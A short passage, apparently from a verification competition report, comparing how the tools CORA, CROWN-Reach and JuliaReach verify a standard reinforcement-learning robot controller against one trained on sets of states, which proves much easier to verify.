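A controller's training can affect the result as much as the choice of tool. The competition includes a robot navigation problem with two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the other. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.
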